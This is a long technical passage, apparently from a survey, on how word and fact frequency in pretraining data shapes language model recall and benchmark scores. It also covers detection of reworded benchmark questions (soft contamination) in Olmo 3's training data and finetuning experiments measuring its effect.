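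Accuracy also depends on which name a question uses for its subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same factual questions, using different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy rose both with the frequency of the name used and with the combined frequency of all the entity's names. Familiar wording therefore seems to help a model produce a fact, beyond the effect of how often the subject appears in training text.

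### How frequency affects newer and larger models

As of late 2026, frequency still affects how well large models recall facts. The strongest models tested have stored nearly all the facts in one sample from English Wikipedia, including those on little-read pages, but they often fail to produce the rarer ones when asked. Smaller open models still lack most obscure facts.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, or after reading the passage and a question. Then they asked about the fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without the passage, however,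 it could produce only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most-read pages. The passage, typically about 100 words long, may have helped models guess some answers when testing for storage, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess.

Reasoning before answering helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of them by 20.1 points, to about 83%, which is close to its recall of popular facts without reasoning. The gap in recall between popular and rare facts shrank from 21 points to 12.5. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) likewise found that reasoning lets models recall facts they otherwise couldn't, even when a question needs only one step. It also found that a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to answer wrongly.

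Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They drew 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of facts known in Arabic rose from 6.5% at 12 billion parameters to 12.9% at 31 billion. Letting the smaller model reason raised its share to 9.0%.

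The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Aijaz and colleagues tested smaller models on more obscure facts. They conclude that the models lacked the knowledge, partly because repeated attempts almost never produced the answer. But they didn't show the models the original passages, so the models may have stored some of the facts without being able to recall them.

This result is also a reason for caution about coverage measures. Developers routinely include Wikipedia in training text, so most of these facts probably appeared in the training text at least once. A measure that checks only whether something occurs in the corpus, as mass coverage does for words, would count them as covered.

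Larger models reach further into the rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. They summarised the results for 16 of the models as

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. By that formula, a model ten times as large can make up for a topic about 1,600 times as rare. Size explained 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency another 18%. The genuine papers that Llama 3.1 8B listed had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model.

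Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in that study, hardly correlated with frequency (0.02). It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, but one pair of topics is weak evidence that frequency has a large effect.

Progress on obscure facts seems to come mainly from model size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points, while newer models of the same size did no better than older ones. Reasoning added only 2.3 points on average, ranging from −11 to +17, and Li attributes much of the loss in some models to their declining to answer more often. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked about obscure facts that have more than one verified answer. The three strongest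 models gave at least one of the answers in more than 97% of cases. Giving all of them was much harder, and the best open model with over a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time.

Further training on new text doesn't easily make up for an entity's rarity in the original pretraining text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that an entity's frequency in that text was the best predictor of whether a model learned updated facts about it. Models learned few or no updated facts about rare entities.

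Retrieval works better because it puts a relevant page in the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy improved most on rare facts and ended up higher than on common ones. *RPDR* (2026) still uses retrieval for rare facts, but it defines a rare question only by how often its subject appears, which Kandpal and colleagues found insufficient.

Most of the newer studies use a substitute for the true counts. Calderon and colleagues use page views, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the general word frequency of country names. A weak link between a substitute and accuracy may only mean that the substitute is poor. In Aijaz and colleagues' study, for example, the share of facts unknown to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in Arabic fell only from 91% in the least-viewed tenth to 82% in the most-viewed tenth.

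### Whether rare questions are harder or worse written

Rare questions may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to training text. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, by measuring how well people answered with access to the relevant page. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and so did the GPT-Neo models when given the right paragraph. This is good evidence that the rare questions in that set were no harder to understand, although it doesn't show that they would be equally easy to learn.

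Questions about obscure facts are harder to write well. Li's audit found that about 12% of the harder questions drawn from Wikidata had an ambiguous name, such as a painting called "Madonna and Child". Of the most obscure candidate questions on a wider range of facts, 33% to 46% failed a check against the web. A model can get such questions wrong however much text it was trained on. After Li removed 89 of the 1,400 questions for problems like these, the relation between model size and accuracy became slightly closer.

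A different problem with Smith and colleagues' task is that rare topics have fewer correct answers, which would make them harder even if a model had read about each paper equally often. A model asked about climate change can list any ten of about 1.2 million works, including the most famous. The database had only 32 works on rural school dropout, so ten correct references would be nearly a third of them.

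Wrong answer keys and marking errors cannot explain most of what Aijaz and colleagues found. They checked 1,500 of their answers against the source text, which contradicted none of them. Their automatic marking was wrong in 5% to 13% of cases, usually because it rejected a correct answer, but that is far too rare to explain unknown rates of 67% or more.

### What a frequency gap means on a factual test

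On a factual test, a gap in scores between common and rare items shows that models learn facts from text and learn or recall them better after more exposure. The gap isn't evidence that the questions leaked, and it doesn't make the score invalid as a measure of what the model knows. But the score depends on the test's mix of common and rare facts, so a high score on well-known facts is weak evidence that the model knows obscure ones.

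The same gap is more troubling on a reasoning test, because the score is supposed to hold for unfamiliar numbers and situations. Word frequencies are a poor way to detect this gap. Scores on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, did not vary with UCE when Kim and colleagues compared models trained on different corpora, and counts of single words don't measure whether a model can do the calculation.

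Co-occurrence counts don't show how a model learned a fact. Trivia sites print questions with their answers, so a page that reproduces a TriviaQA question usually mentions both entities and counts as a matching document. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted matching documents, they would have removed such pages along with encyclopedia articles. Their experiment therefore shows that the matching documents helped the model, but it doesn't separate ordinary learning from contamination. A researcher could separate the two by deleting only the pages that reproduce the question and retraining the model. If accuracy stayed the same, the original model had probably learned the fact from other pages.

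## Word and phrase frequency in studies of finished models

Pretraining is expensive, so most studies of word frequency use models trained by others. Three of these studies relate wording to model behaviour. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) examines how much the words of test items overlap with pretraining text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities that models give to correct answers with counts of related phrases in the corpus. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu and colleagues) searches web text for words whose predictability across 32 models correlates with benchmark scores.

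### What single items add to a comparison of corpora

Suppose a model trained on one corpus scores 70% on a benchmark, a model trained on another scores 60%, and the first corpus matches the benchmark's words better. The first model's extra right answers may come from items whose words are more common in its corpus, or they may be spread over all the items because its corpus is better text in general. The totals would be the same in both cases, but a researcher who has a frequency score and a mark for every item can check whether the model is right more often on items with more common words.

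Because the same model answers every item, the corpus, model size, tokeniser and training recipe can't explain why it gets one item right and another wrong. However, the items differ in more than word frequency, and an item with rare words may also concern an obscure subject or need more steps. Comparing two corpora on one benchmark keeps the items the same, but differences between the models can then confound the result.

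A stricter test would combine the two designs. The researcher would take two models trained from scratch with the same recipe on different corpora, like Kim and colleagues', and look at the items that only one model answers correctly. If word frequency matters, the words in those items should usually be more common in the corpus of the model that answered correctly. Comparing the two models on the same item would largely cancel out the item's own difficulty.

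### Lexical popularity

The arithmetic behind UCE also works for a single item. A simple popularity score is the average number of bits per word:

b(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ P(wᵢ)

where the item *x* has *n* words and P(wᵢ) is the share of the corpus that consists of its *i*-th word. A low score means common wording. In the 1,000-word corpus from the earlier example, "heat melts ice" scores 3.27 bits and "heat sublimes ice" scores 5.15. The researcher then checks whether items with low scores get more right answers.

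Ruzzetti and colleagues used item-level overlap to ask whether models have learned general linguistic abstractions or depend on word patterns that match their training text. They distinguished formal tasks, which test knowledge of the language's rules, such as subject-verb agreement, from functional tasks, which test the use of language for something else, such as drawing an inference. Overlap with the pretraining text mostly helped on functional tasks.

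That correlation alone could reflect easier questions, so Ruzzetti and colleagues also reworded test items while preserving their meaning. This is their main control for difficulty, since the reworded item should require the same knowledge as the original. Models proved fragile under the rewording. The researchers had expected this on functional tasks, but they also found it, to a lesser extent, on formal ones.

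The weaker effect on formal tasks fits older evidence. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) found that some nouns were easier than others across models and grammatical tasks, but that frequency didn't explain which. Models did not do systematically worse with nouns that occur about 100 times in a corpus than with those that occur a million times. A model seems to need only a few examples to learn that a noun is plural, but it may need many more to learn what the noun refers to. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests grammar with sentence pairs of controlled word frequency, reports both robustness and fragility when the words are rare.

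Averaging word frequency over a whole item can also hide the effect of the one word whose frequency matters. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. It averaged accuracy on each item over 27 model conditions and correlated the result with several simple features of the items. The frequency of the answer had the strongest rank correlation with accuracy, at 0.45, ahead of Wikipedia page views at 0.25. The frequency of the rarest clue word had little relation to accuracy.

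A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so other factors made up most of what made a puzzle hard. Some of the correlation may also come from guessing. A model that guesses common words when it can't solve a puzzle will be right more often when the answer is a common word, even if it learned nothing from the clues.

### Distributional memorisation

Wang and colleagues wanted a measure of how far models depend on their training text that would work when nobody had copied the test. They took phrases from each question and its correct answer and used a neural network to keep the pairs with related meanings. For the question about Dante's birthplace, one pair might be "the poet Dante" and "Florence". They then counted the pair in the corpus:

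P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both in the same document) / C(question phrase)

In an invented example, if "the poet Dante" occurred 2,000 times and "Florence" appeared with it 600 times, the result would be 0.3. The second probability is the one the model assigns to the same answer phrase after the question, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. Wang and colleagues call the rank correlation between the two probabilities, over all pairs in a test set, *distributional memorisation*. It is high when the model assigns higher probabilities to answer phrases that appear more often with the question phrase in the corpus.

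They compared this with a measure that looks only at neighboring words. The ∞-gram model predicts each token from the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus, so it can't connect a question phrase to an answer phrase several sentences away. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) later adopted this version of the measure.

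The main models were the Pythia family, with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The tasks were TriviaQA, MMLU, GSM8K and the translation test WMT-09. In models with more than 410 million parameters, accuracy or output quality generally rose with the number of matching phrase pairs on all four tasks. The correlations of probabilities differed much more by task.

| Task | Correlation with phrase-pair counts | Change as models grow |
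|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Strongest for five-word phrases | Falls |
| WMT-09 | Not significant | – |
| GSM8K | Not significant | Ranks disagree more |

On TriviaQA, the ∞-gram correlation stayed below 0.25. Wang and colleagues conclude that models depend on memorisation for factual questions and on generalisation for reasoning and translation.

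The words "memorisation" and "generalisation" have unusual meanings in that conclusion. A model that learned Dante's birthplace from hundreds of pages counts as memorising, even if it never saw the question. Generalisation means only that the model's probabilities don't correlate with how often the corpus links the phrases, so a model that assigned probabilities at random would count as generalising. So would a model that had learned a leaked answer key by heart, because it would give every answer a probability near one, however often the corpus linked the phrases.

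A contamination check is therefore important here. Wang and colleagues report finding no runs of eight or 14 words shared between the tests and the Pile. The eight-word result is hard to accept literally, because a stock opening such as "Which of the following is an example of a" has nine words and probably appears on some quiz page among 207 billion tokens. They may have ignored such matches, but finding none at all is a reason to re-examine the check.

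The evidence for generalisation is weakest on GSM8K. The Pythia models answered fewer than 5% of its questions correctly, so Wang and colleagues measured how closely the models' working resembled the reference solutions. The lack of a correlation in a model that can barely do the task doesn't show that the model reasons. They found the same pattern in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, but the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was only about 3%.

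The translation result has a similar difficulty. Larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occurred in the training text, which Wang and colleagues read as generalisation. But the figure is a count, and a model that translates better may produce more matching pairs of every kind, including pairs found in the training text.

The claim that larger models' predictions follow local phrase counts less closely has better support. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared Pythia models' predictions with scores based on five-word runs in Wikipedia. The correlation fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It was also lower for models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, which suggests that repeated passages account for part of the correlation. *Language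 Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracks similar correlations during pretraining, for runs of one to five words.

The way Wang and colleagues calculate an answer's probability could also create some correlation by itself. They multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens without correcting for length, so a rare name that splits into many tokens can get a low probability even from a model that has learned it.

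A high probability for the correct answer also doesn't guarantee a correct response, because the model may assign a wrong answer an even higher probability. Even for answers that models generate themselves, how well probability predicts correctness varies by benchmark. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found an almost perfect positive correlation between the two on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and a negative one on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

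### Checks on cause and effect

Comparing Pythia models of different sizes holds the corpus fixed, which isn't possible in most studies of finished models. Wang and colleagues also ran two checks on whether the training text caused the behaviour.

For the first, they estimated the influence of individual documents. Training on a document nudges the model's internal numbers in some direction, and the researchers calculated whether the same nudge would make a test answer more probable. They did this at several points in training and added up the results:

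influence = Σₖ (training gradient at checkpoint *k*) · (test gradient at checkpoint *k*)

A gradient lists how the error changes with each of the model's internal numbers, and the dot product of two gradients is positive when the same small change would reduce both errors. On TriviaQA, MMLU and WMT-09, documents containing both the question phrase and the answer phrase had more influence than those containing only the answer phrase. With the largest model, influence was highest on TriviaQA. This measure is more informative than a correlation, but is an approximation based on 50 documents per test item. Kandpal and colleagues tested the same idea more directly by deleting the relevant documents and retraining the model.

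In the second check, only the instruction at the top of the prompt changed. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the instruction to either raise or lower the average frequency of its phrases in the training corpus. The table shows the resulting accuracies.

| Model | TriviaQA, rare phrasing (%) | TriviaQA, common phrasing (%) | GSM8K, rare phrasing (%) | GSM8K, common phrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 9.0 | 17.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
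| Pythia 12B | 23.2 | 28.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 29.8 | 36.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-Instruct 6.9B | 23.2 | 23.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-Instruct 7B | 10.0 | 29.0 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

Common phrasing helped on TriviaQA, by a wide margin for four of the five models. But the instructions also differed in meaning. One common version used the wording "a single word or concise phrase", while its rare counterpart used "a clear and specific word or brief phrase". TriviaQA answers count as correct only if they match exactly, so an instruction that encourages longer answers can lower the score without affecting what the model recalls.

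Wang and colleagues also report that rare phrasing helps on GSM8K. All five differences favor rare phrasing, but they range from only about 1 to 16 questions per thousand. With only one pair of instructions per corpus and task, this is weak evidence that unfamiliar wording encourages reasoning.

### Benchmark signatures

Wu and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary web text rather than on the test questions. A single token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave it. They took about 17 million tokens from RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus, and recorded each token's perplexity under 32 models, with up to 30 preceding words as context. They also had the models' scores on 89 benchmarks, most of which were MMLU subjects or BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

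For each benchmark, they first screened the tokens one at a time. The screening formula compares every pair of models:

γ = Σ sign(score of *k* − score of *l*) × (perplexity rank of *k* − perplexity rank of *l*)

where the sum runs over all pairs of models *k* and *l*. The result is far from zero when perplexity consistently rises or falls with the score. Wu and colleagues kept the top 1% and the bottom 1% of tokens, then built a linear equation that predicts the benchmark score, adding whichever token improved it most. The tokens in the final equation are the benchmark's *signature*, typically about 30 of them.

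Wu and colleagues used 30 tokens to fit the scores of 32 models, adding tokens until the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes complexity, stopped improving. With 32 scores, adding a token improves the criterion if it reduces the remaining squared error by about 6%. Screening leaves roughly 340,000 candidates, and at least one will nearly always do that by chance. An equation with an intercept and 30 tokens can fit 32 scores almost exactly even if the scores are random, so a close fit to the original models proves very little.

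The tests on held-out models are much more informative. Wu and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its scores on 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for guessing the average score. In a stricter test, they chose the tokens using 27 models and predicted the scores of two others, with errors of 6.8 and 7.2 points. The signatures therefore carry some information. But the models range from GPT-2 to Gemma 3 27B, so any measure that separates strong models from weak ones will beat guessing the average. The two new models, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-RW-7B, are also closely related to other models in the study.

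Wu and colleagues tested whether signatures only reflect general ability by using one task's tokens to predict scores on another. The error was 22.3 points, worse than guessing the average, compared with 2.1 points when they used a task's own tokens. They conclude that each signature contains information specific to its task. However, they got the 2.1 by refitting the equation to the same task they chose the tokens for, so the earlier 7.6 is a fairer comparison. Tokens that fitted one task's scores by accident would also fail to predict scores on another.

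The signatures are more convincing for comparing benchmarks than for explaining single scores. Wu and colleagues standardised the perplexities within each model, since weak models have high perplexity on nearly all text. They then averaged each model's perplexity over each benchmark's signature and correlated the averages for pairs of benchmarks across models. The average correlation was 0.285 for benchmarks with the same function, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.105 for benchmarks with different functions. When they repeated the procedure for BIG-Bench Hard using text from another corpus, Dolma, the pattern of correlations between tasks was much the same (0.895).

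Raw scores correlated at around 0.8 for benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format, whatever the subject, while family and format had no significant effect on signatures. For example, raw scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark. Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including later training, shared skills such as reading, and contamination that affects a whole family of tests at once. The raw-score correlations are a warning about validity, because they show that two tests can rank models similarly for reasons that have little to do with their subjects.

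The tokens are often puzzling. One in the coding signature is "evil", in a passage about Edgar Allan Poe's raven, and it has a positive coefficient. Taken literally, this means that models that gave the word a lower probability did better at coding, other tokens being equal. A token in the instruction-following signature is "Malaysia", after a mention of the city of Putrajaya. Predicting it requires a geographical fact that larger models are more likely to have learned. Signatures for knowledge tests tend to resemble the tests' subjects, but those for abilities such as logic mostly don't.

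A signature therefore doesn't measure word coverage. Wu and colleagues test all 32 models on the same RedPajama passages and don't count how often the words appear in each model's own training text. They treat low perplexity as a sign of exposure, but a larger model can have lower perplexity after the same exposure, and most of the 32 models had further training after pretraining. The models also differ in corpus, tokeniser and training recipe as well as size, and 32 models are far too few to separate the effects of these differences.

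### When common wording goes with easier questions

Item-level studies avoid that problem but must account for differences in difficulty between items. For example, a benchmark might have 500 everyday questions and 500 technical ones, with common wording in 400 of the everyday questions and 100 of the technical ones, and rarer wording in the rest. If a model answers 80% of everyday questions and 50% of technical ones correctly, regardless of wording, it will get 74% of the commonly worded items right and 56% of the others. This 18-point gap comes entirely from subject matter and disappears if the researcher compares items within each subject.

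Wang and colleagues found that small models' accuracy on MMLU fell below 10% on questions with about 150 matching phrase pairs, and that these questions involved more mathematics and reasoning. They later analysed knowledge and reasoning subjects separately, which partly controls for this difference. Difficulty alone can't explain the dip, since guessing among four options gives 25%. The group may have contained very few questions, or wrong options that the models were especially likely to choose. Their count also adds up all the pairs in an item, so longer questions tend to look more familiar.

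*The Shared Word* records how both people and models did on each puzzle. The human results can help show whether puzzles with common answers are easier for reasons unrelated to exposure. But if people also find those puzzles easier, that doesn't prove exposure is irrelevant, because people learn common words from experience too. Kandpal and colleagues' comparison was less affected by this problem because people had the relevant page in front of them.

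## Reworded questions and source passages in Olmo 3's training data

Word counts and searches for copied phrases will not detect a reworded test question. To find one, a researcher needs the training text itself. The Allen Institute for AI published the text used to train its Olmo 3 models, and other researchers have searched it for reworded questions. Those researchers have also trained the models further on such questions to see how much scores rise.

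*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training text a *semantic duplicate* if it has the same content as a test item but different wording. Training on such texts is soft contamination.

### One question in two wordings

Suppose a test asks, "A bakery sells 14 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. If each loaf costs 3 dollars, how much money does the bakery take in over the two days?" The answer is (14 + 28) × 3 = 126 dollars. A worksheet in the corpus might have this version: "On Monday a shop sold 14 loaves of bread, and on Tuesday it sold double that number. At 3 dollars a loaf, what were its total earnings for both days?"

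Word coverage of the test question is 100% in any large web corpus, because all its words, such as "bakery" and "loaves", are common. Deleting the worksheet would not change that. A 13-gram search does not find the worksheet either, because the longest runs of words it shares with the 31-word question are two words long, such as "14 loaves".

A meaning-based search turns each text into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that BETR uses, and compares two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

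cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

This is 1 when the lists are proportional and usually much lower for unrelated texts. A person or a language model then reads the closest pairs and decides which are duplicates. The table gives invented similarities for four texts that the corpus might contain.

| Text in the corpus | 13-gram search | Cosine similarity | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worksheet's version | No match | 0.85 | Duplicate |
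| "A bakery sells 14 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. Which day was busier?" | Match | 0.80 | Not a duplicate |
| A problem about an orchard that sells 9 crates on Saturday and three times as many on Sunday, at 5 dollars each | No match | 0.70 | Depends on the definition |
| A lesson on multiplying quantity by price | No match | 0.50 | Not a duplicate |

The 13-gram search misses the worksheet and flags a question that has a different answer.

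Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found both errors with real benchmarks. Two different questions about group theory matched because they listed the options "True, True" and "False, False" in the same order. Paraphrases of MMLU questions escaped detection, yet training on them raised Llama 2 13B's score from 54.8% to 85.9%. A high similarity threshold misses some paraphrases and a low one flags ordinary questions on the same subject, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the closest matches.

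### How many duplicates Olmo 3's training data contain

The developers had already removed many copied questions from the text for midtraining, a later stage that uses selected material. According to their report, *Olmo 3* (2025), they searched this text for runs of words from their benchmarks and found entire test sets. They did not clean the main pretraining text this way. Removing the copies from the midtraining text lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. On GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model trained on the cleaned text did better, perhaps because the copies had a different format from the test.

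Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for reworded questions. They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data and for all the data used to train the base model to follow instructions, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They compared these with four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (competitive programming), MuSR (murder mysteries told as long stories) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

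For MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers took up to 100 of the closest texts per test item from each training dataset and had Gemini 3 Flash classify each pair of text and test item. A text counted as a duplicate if it set the same task, or a harder one whose solution would also solve the test item, but not if it solved only part of the item. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the duplicates. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand, and their labels mostly agreed with the model's.

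| Benchmark | Test items with at least one duplicate | Type of duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 100% | Almost all semantic |
| CodeForces | 75.9% | Mostly semantic |
| ZebraLogic | At least 49.5% | Exact |
| MuSR | None found | – |

Filtering by 13-gram overlap would have removed only 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.09% of the CodeForces ones.

The 100% figure for MBPP is weaker evidence than it looks, because one false match is enough to count an item as duplicated. In repeated trials on hand-labelled MBPP pairs, Gemini 3 Flash called unrelated pairs duplicates 4.5% of the time. If its errors were independent, comparing each test item with 100 unrelated texts would yield at least one false duplicate for 99% of items (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The recheck should have caught some of these errors. For about 90% of MBPP items, the single closest text was already judged a duplicate, which is better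 evidence because a 4.5% error rate could not produce that result.

The single closest text was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces items. In the CodeForces trials, the judge never labeled an unrelated pair a duplicate, but it missed 30% of the pairs in which the training text contained a harder version of the task. The true CodeForces figure may therefore be higher than 75.9%, especially because the search covered so little of the pretraining data.

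The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for correct answers. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so general improvement could also explain the later rise.

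### What training on duplicates did to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned (further trained) the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on a small dataset of exact or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. They call the items in that half *seen* and the rest *unseen*. For comparison, they also finetuned the model on near neighbors, the texts from the corpus that had the most similar embeddings but weren't duplicates.

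The last column of the table gives accuracy on a related benchmark: True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Finetuning text | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories with the same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Near neighbors | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
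| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Near neighbors | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Paraphrased tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Near neighbors | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalisation* for gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. In their clearest case, MuSR, training on duplicates of 125 murder mysteries raised the model's score just as much on the other 125, so it can't simply have memorised who committed each murder. But its score on True Detective, another set of detective stories, didn't change.

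The other two benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic, and many of its "unseen" puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's training data. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on a different benchmark, HumanEval, by 11.7 points, so their effect was not shallow. That gain is also better established than the 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP items. If the scores are independent, the HumanEval gain is about 2.2 times its standard error and the MBPP gain about 1.5 times.

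Even for MuSR, there is limited evidence that the gain is shallow. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so a modest improvement in solving mysteries might not show up there. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing related benchmarks on which the model already does well.

The near-neighbor comparison is also weak for MuSR, because the corpus contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery. The closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.4. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the comparison that similar subject matter alone doesn't produce the gain, but training on other detective puzzles might have helped.

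The worked answers may explain much of the MuSR gain. In a shorter run with answers by GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy reached 81% to 83%, compared with 86% to 87% with answers by Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0% on MuSR, and Opus 4.5 scores 91.6%. Olmo 3 may therefore have learned how a stronger model works through this kind of mystery, which would help equally on seen and unseen stories.

### A smaller share of duplicates

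Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a mixture closer to real training data, where only some examples are duplicates. Among the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP item, about 40% were duplicates of it, which works out to 4 duplicates per item in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The table shows accuracy on the unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data.

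| Base model | No duplicates (%) | Semantic duplicates (%) | Exact duplicates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and about half of the later gap occurred because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

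The dose is realistic for a single item but high overall, since one in 20 training examples was a MuSR mystery. It is also based on MBPP, whose simple tasks people write repeatedly, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows the effect such a dose would have, but not that MuSR scores are inflated in practice.

Reworded questions have affected at least one released model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased material derived from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, got into the training text of the model Soofi S. A data-preparation program selected the test questions because their file was labeled "train". The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout this stage of training but missed the contamination, because the GPQA score rose slowly, as it would have if the model had really been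 improving.

### Familiar passages with unfamiliar questions

As with GPT-3's reading tests, a corpus can contain the passage a question is about without the question itself. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examines this for tests of inference between sentences. Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One of these tests is ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. ANLI has three rounds, and the premises in the first two are passages from Wikipedia.

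Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for two 13-word runs from each premise (the source passage) and each hypothesis (the statement written about it). They used the pretraining text of OLMo 2, because no index of Olmo 3's was available yet, and treat the results as a minimum for Olmo 3. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, 71% in the second and 34% in the third, compared with 21% for MNLI, an older test of the same kind. They found only 1% to 4% of the hypotheses that were long enough to search for.

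A test can look leaked because its passages are familiar to the model. One common check measures the probabilities of the least likely tokens in each item, on the theory that text the model was trained on contains fewer very unlikely tokens. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar to Olmo 3 32B of all the tests, although their hypotheses were nearly absent from the corpus.

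Masked-word guessing can mislead in a different way. The researcher hides a word in each test item and asks the model to fill it in, and a high success rate is taken as evidence that the model has seen the items. But if the premise is "A woman is tuning a cello backstage" and the hypothesis is "The cello is out of tune", with "cello" hidden in the hypothesis, the model can copy the word from the premise even if it has never seen the item.

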